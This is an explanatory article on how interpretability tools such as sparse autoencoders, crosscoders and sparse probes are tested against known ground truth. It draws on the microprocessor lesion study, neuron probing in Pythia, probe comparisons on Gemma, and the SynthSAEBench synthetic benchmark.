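# Crosscoders and sparse probes: testing interpretability tools against known ground truth

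## Features, ground truth and the microprocessor test

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes the individual steps by hand. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and their builders mostly cannot explain how they produce a given answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares building them to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

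Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside such networks. Researchers in the field use tools such as crosscoders and sparse probes to look for the properties of an input that a network represents internally. The results are hard to check for an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of the right answers and a wrong result can look much like a correct one. Researchers therefore also test their tools on cases where they have some ground truth, meaning facts about the network or its data that they know independently of the tool.

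### Features and superposition

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes each token's activation, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that may be thousands of entries long. In layers where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons.

A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. "This text is in French" might be one. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions and tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

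The working hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Network architecture also supports the hypothesis, because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

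Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of representing one feature each. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

Three features in two dimensions show how this works. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2) and W₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction (multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results). When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two stray values are interference. A ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct values, 1, 0, 0. If feature 2 is also on at strength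 1, the activation becomes (½, √3/2), the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and after the ReLU both features come back at half strength. With all three on, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features. So the scheme works only when features are sparse, that is, when they seldom occur together.

Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress an input x, whose entries were the features, into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. They gave x five features of varying importance and h two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it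 stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. As the triangle above shows, negative interference adds no error if a ReLU removes it, whereas all interference adds error in a linear network. Activation vectors with more dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

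A network may also leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with n equally important features and m dimensions, and sorts the outcomes by r, the effective number of features the network represents. If r is at most m, the directions can stay perpendicular. If r is between m and n, they have to overlap and some features are still missing. The network represents every feature only when r = n. An experimenter who puts a property into the data therefore cannot assume that the network has a direction for it.

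Elhage and colleagues had to use synthetic data because, as they put it, "we don't have any ground truth for features". They say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

### From activations back to features

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, researchers can try to recover those directions from a large collection of activations. To do this, they train a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one layer. Its encoder multiplies an activation a by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a ReLU or a similar function. The result is a vector z, usually much longer than a, whose entries are called latents and are mostly zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent, scales that direction by the latent's value and adds the results into a reconstruction â. Training minimises the reconstruction error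 ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on active latents, often λ Σ|zᵢ|, where the constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions instead cap the number of latents that can be active at once. The decoder's directions form the SAE's dictionary, and the average number of latents active on one input is its L0.

That objective does not refer to the network's features. Researchers hope that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss is also the one the network uses, but a latent may not match a feature, and a low reconstruction error does not prove that it does.

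A crosscoder extends the SAE by using one shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers or several models. A sparse probe is a classifier trained on labelled data to predict a property of the input from at most k neurons or latents.

### Labels, directions and computations

"Ground truth" can refer to knowledge of three different things. A researcher may know the labels of the inputs, such as which sentences are in French. She may know which directions in the activations represent particular features, for example because she put them there. Or she may know the computation, the steps by which the network turns its input into its output.

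Suppose a network's only task is to count the words in a sentence, and every test sentence is correctly labeled French or English. A classifier trained on the activations might predict the label almost perfectly. The network could have a single direction for French, or it could have separate directions for accented letters, for "le" and for "est", which the classifier adds together. The labels are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to identify the directions. We also can't use them to work out the computation, because the count could stay the same if all information about the language were erased from the activations. French words differ from English words, and some of that difference can remain in the activations even if no later step uses it.

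Knowledge of the computation is the hardest kind of ground truth to get for a trained network. The best-known attempt to test tools against it used a microprocessor instead of a neural network.

### The microprocessor as a test subject

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience data analyses to a computer chip. Neuroscientists were collecting ever larger recordings of brain activity, expecting that enough data and good algorithms would yield understanding. Textbooks explain how a chip works, so readers can check whether the analyses lead to a correct understanding of it, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

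Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring of all 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator based on that wiring reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it for ten seconds each, and treated the games as "behaviours", as if the chip were an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, and the recordings cover little more than the games starting up.

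They also had a clear idea of what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit that combines them contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Undergraduates learn this hierarchy, and the test was whether any of the analyses would lead towards it.

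The most direct experiment imitated brain lesions. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist with data like these might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game needs during start-up and another does not. The causal effect is real, but it is a mistake to name a part after the behaviour that fails without it.

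Tuning curves did no better. In neuroscience, a tuning curve plots how strongly a cell responds as some property of the stimulus varies. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had most recently drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single peak. None of the five they display has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. They think this is probably because spike rate and brightness both change from one stage of the game to another. As with the French sentences, an accurate label (brightness) and a strong statistical relation did not identify the mechanism.

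For dimensionality reduction they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Of the methods they tried, this is the most similar to an SAE. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared each component with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they knew. Two components closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method did recover real internal variables, but a few good matches are less impressive than they look, because there were 150 pairs to compare and only the most interpretable ones were shown. Even taken at face value, the matches show that the chip has a clock and reads and writes memory, but don't explain how it adds two numbers.

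The remaining analyses had similar results. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections divided the transistors in one region into several "types", though the chip physically has only one type of transistor. Average activity over patches of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal, inferred influences between parts of the chip. Some were correct, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The circuit diagram was needed to tell which of the inferred influences were real.

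The study's case against these methods has limits. Jonas and Kording judged for themselves whether a result amounted to understanding, with no score that someone else could recompute. They also concede that their experiments were partly responsible for the poor results. Starting up three games uses only a narrow range of the chip's functions, and the lesions would have been more informative if Jonas and Kording had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was executing. Better theory would have helped too, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Still, the study shows that respectable methods, given complete and noise-free data, can produce findings that look publishable but don't explain the mechanism.

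They proposed regularly using simulated processors to validate methods. A simulated processor produces as much data as anyone wants and permits any intervention, and researchers can check a method's output against a known answer. They describe this test as a sieve for ideas, because there is little reason to expect a method that fails on a simple processor to work on a brain.

### Designed, evolved and trained systems

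Not everyone accepted the comparison. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says that when he presented the work at a workshop at MIT, part of the audience loved it and part told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the analogy "provocative, but misleading" in the same article. A small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Brain circuits change as they learn and can often compensate when another circuit fails, and the brain has no separate software. Sejnowski argues that methods suited to one need not work on the other.

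Jonas and Kording grant that brains and microprocessors differ and that one should be wary of generalising from one to the other. They answer that many of the differences, such as the chip's fewer modules and lack of randomness, should have made the chip easier to understand. This is a fair reply about difficulty, but a weaker one about whether the methods suit the chip. A method can fail on an easy system because its assumptions do not hold there, and Jonas and Kording had no comparison system on which the same methods succeeded.

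In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij make a more basic version of the objection. They argue that reverse engineering extracts know-how from things people have engineered and cannot make sense of things nobody engineered. They list Jonas and Kording among the many who treat reverse engineering as a method for studying the mind. Neural networks are only partly engineered. People choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, but the training procedure sets the weights, and no design drawing shows which part does what.

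In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) prefers trained networks to a chip as a testing ground for brain research. Experimenters can observe and alter every unit in a network, as they can in the simulated processor, but a network's units also resemble neurons, at least in taking weighted sums of their inputs. She considers a test valid only if the system does not violate the tool's assumptions. By that standard, a 6502 would be a poor subject for an SAE, since nobody has reason to expect its transistor states to be sums of sparse directions.

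Lindsay goes further and sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works. An analyst who already knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing and then credit the method. Invented test cases also tend to contain the simple mechanisms people already expect. She wants researchers instead to use a tool to form a hypothesis about the network and then run an experiment that could refute it.

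The advice is sound, but such an experiment checks only what the tool reported. Counting what the tool missed requires a full list of what was there, which is hard to get for a trained network. Ordinary training leaves researchers unsure which algorithm the network learned. If they force a chosen algorithm into the network, as with the small transformers in the InterpBench benchmark, they know the algorithm, but the network may not resemble one that ordinary training would produce.

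## Sparse probes on language models with labelled text

Labels are the easiest kind of ground truth to get, since anyone can collect French and English sentences and record the language of each. They are also the only ground truth a probe needs. Researchers use sparse probes to find how few neurons or latents are enough to predict a property of the text.

### How a sparse probe works

A linear probe computes a score w·a + b from an activation a by multiplying each entry of a by a weight in w, adding up the products and adding an offset b. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns this score into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

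An ordinary linear probe can spread its weights over thousands of entries, which makes it hard to say where the property is. A k-sparse probe may use at most k of them. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since a layer of 2,048 neurons already has 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. Researchers therefore usually take a shortcut:

1. Run the language model on the labelled texts and record its activations at one layer. If the label applies to a whole text, average the activations over its tokens or use only the last token.
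2. For each neuron or latent, compute the mean activation on the positive examples and on the negative examples, and take the absolute difference.
3. Keep the k units with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those k units alone.
5. Test it on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step guards against choosing latents that match the labels by luck. Suppose a researcher has ten labelled texts and 131,072 latents that each switch on or off at random, like a fair coin. Each latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about 128 latents will match them perfectly. On new texts, those latents will do no better than chance.

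In this example, k = 1 is enough to tell French from English. Two French sentences produce the activations (2.1, 0.3, 0.9) and (1.8, 0.5, 0.2) on three neurons, and two English sentences produce (0.1, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). The French means are (1.95, 0.4, 0.55) and the English means are (0.15, 0.3, 0.7), so the absolute differences are 1.8, 0.1 and 0.15. The first neuron has by far the largest difference, so the probe uses that one. It might have weight 5 and offset −5. A new French sentence with activation 1.6 then gets a probability of σ(3), or 95%, of being French, and a new English one with activation 0.3 gets σ(−3.5), or 3%.

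In the next case, three neurons all respond to "social security", but each also responds to some other phrase:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Half the examples are "social security" and the rest are divided equally among the other phrases. Each of the three neurons has a mean activation of 1 on the positive examples and ⅔ on the negative ones, so they tie in the ranking. With k = 1, the best the probe can do is flag everything that activates neuron A. This catches every "social security" but also every "prime factors", so its accuracy is 5/6. A second neuron doesn't help, because on neurons A and B the activation for "social security", (1, 1), is exactly halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no straight line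 can separate it from both. With k = 3, the probe adds up the activations, sets its threshold at 2.5 and classifies every example correctly.

### Single neurons in seven language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used k-sparse probes to search the neurons of seven language models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The labels covered more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and the occupations of people named in it. The researchers used the difference in means only as a first filter. To choose the final k neurons, they either ran an exact search, which is feasible for small k, or repeatedly fitted a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

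One experiment probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different separately. For each compound, it found many individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from word pairs containing only one of its words. But on a much larger body of text, those neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probes had scored well because the labelled data did not include such phrases.

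The three-neuron example above is a simplified version of what they found next. By adding the activations of three neurons from the same layer, they separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because a token can complete only one of them at a time. Their features therefore never occur together, which avoids the kind of interference that halved the readings in the three-feature triangle.

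Neurons that respond to whole contexts looked simpler. One was active almost only on French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues think each of these neurons represents a single feature, but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, although the results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size.

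A probe that fails at k = 1 but succeeds at a larger k does not by itself establish superposition. A network could have one neuron for each sport, and a probe for "athlete" would then need several of them even though each represents one thing. Researchers can recognise this case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. This check does not work if the label combines several features that occur together. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer", all active at once.

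The choice of negative examples matters just as much. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a probe may find a neuron for people in general. If it contrasts them with other names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true examples that the probe finds, and 1 is perfect.) But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

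### SAE latents against raw activations

Gao and colleagues extended the same method to the latents of SAEs in 2024, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). It has become a common way to evaluate SAEs. A typical evaluation, in *AbsTopK* (2025), covers 35 tasks such as identifying a programming language, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each. A high score means that a few latents are enough to predict the label, but a probe on the original activations might do as well or better, so the score doesn't show that the SAE was worth training.

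In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made that comparison. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents contain no extra information, but they could make the existing information easier for a probe to use. If one latent matches the property, a probe can find that latent from a few examples and has fewer irrelevant weights to fit to noise. This advantage should be largest when the data are scarce or poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues designed their tests around those conditions.

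They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B model and SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. They ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between the two classes on the last token and kept the top 16 or 128. They tried five probing methods on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

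With so many methods, one may do best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose a method, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. When the labels were noisy or the test texts were changed, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations.

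| Condition | What the experiment varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | SAE probes won the selection on 14 of 113 datasets, and test AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain from SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | Raw activations did better |
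| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for instance by translation, in 8 datasets | Raw activations did better |

The selection procedure does not explain these results. In the scarce-data test it broke ties in favour of SAE probes, and direct comparisons of the best probes led to the same conclusion. The main results, apart from covariate shift, also held on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs with more latents active at once gave better probes, which fits poorly with the idea that sparser descriptions are closer to the concepts people label.

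The covariate-shift test included a dataset of sentences with or without the phrase "living room". One latent identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent failed as a general detector of living rooms, but it may still match a feature in the network, which could well represent the English phrase alone. The labels define the concept a person had in mind, which may differ from the concepts the network uses.

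Earlier work had been more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a dataset about biological weapons. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Pooling raw activations by their highest values works poorly, because the individual entries are unlikely to mean anything by themselves. Adding a baseline probe that learned how much weight to give each token made the comparison fairer, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

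SAE probes did seem useful for inspecting the datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent fired on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But any classifier that departs from the labels will score well on those sentences, and over all the sentences the latent and the regression were about equally accurate. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

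Other datasets had correct labels, but probes could predict them from superficial features of the text instead of the property being labelled. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Another latent separated news topics with AUCs of about 0.99, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute to differences in text length.

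They call their study a single data point rather than a verdict on SAEs. They concede that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, since logistic regression can find a direction without them when it has enough examples. Poor probing results are therefore weak evidence that the latents are wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that probes on raw activations still do better on artificial data with planted features, with a mean F1 of 0.974 against about 0.88 for the best SAE. Good results are also only weak evidence that the latents are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly frozen random weights came within 3–8% of fully trained ones in probes on five latents.

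Attempts to improve SAE probes have had mixed success. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) used all the latents, pooled them over tokens and reduced each one to on or off. They reported better results than ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but the ordinary probes again used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off step in their own pooled test, and it made the results worse. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design that beat existing SAEs on the probing tasks in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets.

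### Decodable information and used information

As in the word-counting example, a probe can predict a label perfectly even if the probe itself computes the property from other information, or if the network never uses that information. Researchers have proposed controls for both possibilities.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the risk that a probe succeeds by memorising labels. Its example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. A probe could do well by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define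 selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network memorises so well. Restricting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. The control also changed a comparison between layers. Accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but selectivity was higher (31.4), possibly because the identity of each word is harder to read there.

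Selectivity is a simple subtraction, but it is hard to interpret. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language, where "walk" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table of each word's tag solves the control task for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes ran on a model with random weights, so it also depends on how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

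Sparse probes have less capacity to memorise. With k = 1, the regression fits one weight and one offset, which is far too few parameters to store random tags for thousands of words. The choice of unit adds some flexibility, but a unit that fits the training data by luck will do poorly on held-out data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if that is right, high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property, because selectivity is computed without the network's output.

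Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data that made a property useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision, and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then used a probe to tell past from present tense, with chance at 50%. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Across all the types, and in similar tests for singular and plural nouns, the two accuracies were always within three percentage points of each other.

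Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. It was still about the same whether or not tense varied in training. The past-tense data were imperfect, since the automatic labelling matched the probe's own tense labels only 89% of the time.

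Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with artificial data. The networks compared two strings of letters and had to report whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

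These experiments show that a network can encode a property it doesn't need. The method requires training a new network on data in which the property is useless, so it can't be used to test whether an existing language model needs, say, tense. The natural test for an existing model is to remove the information and see what changes.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) altered the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, so that they no longer encoded a property such as part of speech. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts the word and measured how its predictions changed. The simplest way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, take the direction u of its weights, scaled to length 1, and replace each activation a with a − (a·u)u. The probe then gives every activation the same score. A new probe may still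 detect the property along another direction, so the experimenter can repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds.

If the predictions change, the network was using something that the procedure removed, but not necessarily the property itself, because directions in superposition overlap. In the three-feature triangle, removing the direction of feature 1 also lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to ¾. Deleting the same number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage, but it can't separate a property from others closely tied to it. Ravichander and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that the network doesn't need the property if performance survives the removal, but that a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean the property was important. Surviving performance shows that the property isn't needed only if the removal was complete, and a linear method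 can leave behind information that a later, nonlinear layer can read.

Sparse probes allow a more limited removal test, in which the experimenter switches off the neurons the probe selects. Gurnee and colleagues set their French neurons to zero and measured the loss, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. In the 70-million-weight model, switching off a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected, so the model did use that neuron when processing French. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the increase was only 0.2%. This could mean that the neuron matters little, or that others among the model's roughly 524,000 neurons have the same function. A sparse probe is poorly suited to distinguishing these explanations because it tends to leave out any neuron that duplicates one it has already selected.

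## A synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features

Labelled text does not show which directions a language model uses for its features. Researchers can know the directions if they generate the activations themselves instead of taking them from a language model. Many papers on SAEs include a small test of this kind, some with fewer than ten features. Each paper tends to build its own test, so the results are hard to compare. In *SynthSAEBench*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso offer a much larger, standard version.

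The SynthSAEBench-16k dataset has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. For every activation, researchers know which features are on, how strong each one is, and its direction. This ground truth covers labels and directions but not computation, because no network produces or uses the activations.

### How the benchmark makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first give each feature a random vector of length 1 as its direction. With so many more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After a short optimisation that pushes the directions apart, a feature's nearest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about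 this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

Each feature also has a firing rate, the share of inputs that activate it. The rates fall with rank, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, because concept frequencies in natural data seem to fall in a similar way. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, which imitate the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 features stand alone.

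The generator then makes each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a number gᵢ for each feature i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The draws have 25 random components in common, so some features tend to come on together.
2. Turn feature i on if gᵢ is above a threshold that gives the right firing rate. The threshold is 0.25 for a rate of 40% and 3.29 for a rate of 0.05%.
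3. Turn off every child whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random. (The generator raises the children's rates beforehand to make up for these losses.)
4. Give each remaining feature a random strength cᵢ, with a mean between 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. Scale each child's strength by its parent's. If "dog" has an average strength of 5 but is at 6 on this input, a "golden retriever" strength of 4 becomes 4.8.
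5. Multiply each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and add everything up, along with a fixed offset b. The activation is a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

About 34 features are active in an average activation. One GPU can generate 300,000 activations per second, and training an SAE on 200 million of them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

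### Scoring directions and firing

The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the decoder's directions match the planted ones, and F1 measures whether latents fire when they should.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features, A, B and C, which are on in 40, 20 and 10 out of 100 inputs. An SAE has learned three latents:

| Latent | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Inputs on which it fires | Of these, inputs with its nearest feature on | F1 |
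|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |

The MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents and features when each latent is paired with a different feature and the pairing makes that average as large as possible. The best pairing here is 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, for an MCC of (1 + 0.8 + 0.28)/3, or 0.69. Latent 3 is almost a copy of A, but A is already paired with latent 1, which matches it better. If latents could share a feature and each were paired with its nearest one, the average would be 0.92, which would hide that the SAE missed C.

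F1 treats each latent as a classifier for its nearest feature, and two latents may share a nearest feature. If P is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is on, and R is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent fires, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Latent 2 fires on 30 inputs, and B is on in 15 of them, so P is 0.5. B is on in 20 inputs in total, so R is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. Latent 3 fires only when A is on, but it fires on only a quarter of the inputs with A, so its F1 is 0.4. The SAE's score is the mean over its latents, 0.67.

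### What each type of SAE recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

- A standard SAE uses a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the latents' values.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest values in a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next.
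- A Matryoshka SAE also works this way, but its first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the others. So do its first 512 and its first 2,048. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features.
- A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the procedure on what is left.

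*SynthSAEBench* gives these averages for an L0 of 25, which is roughly the number of active features per input among the 4,096 most common ones. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect.

| SAE type | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
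| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Standard deviations between training runs were below 0.005, so luck doesn't explain the ranking. All five types did far better on MCC than random directions, which would have a similarity of only about 0.15 to their nearest feature, but none came close to full recovery. The activations contain the missing information, since logistic regression probes did better.

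Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions and the worst F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, which should make reconstruction harder. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAE types but rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their MCC and F1 fell.

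The selection procedure may explain this. Let r be the part of the activation not yet reconstructed and w a latent's direction, a unit vector. Subtracting (w·r)w from r reduces its squared length by (w·r)². The error therefore shrinks whenever w points even partly along r, whether or not the corresponding feature is on. With thousands of directions in a few hundred dimensions, one nearly always fits r fairly well by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs overfit the overlap between features. They suggest that this may also be why the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs, which can't search for a good fit this way, are so hard to beat.

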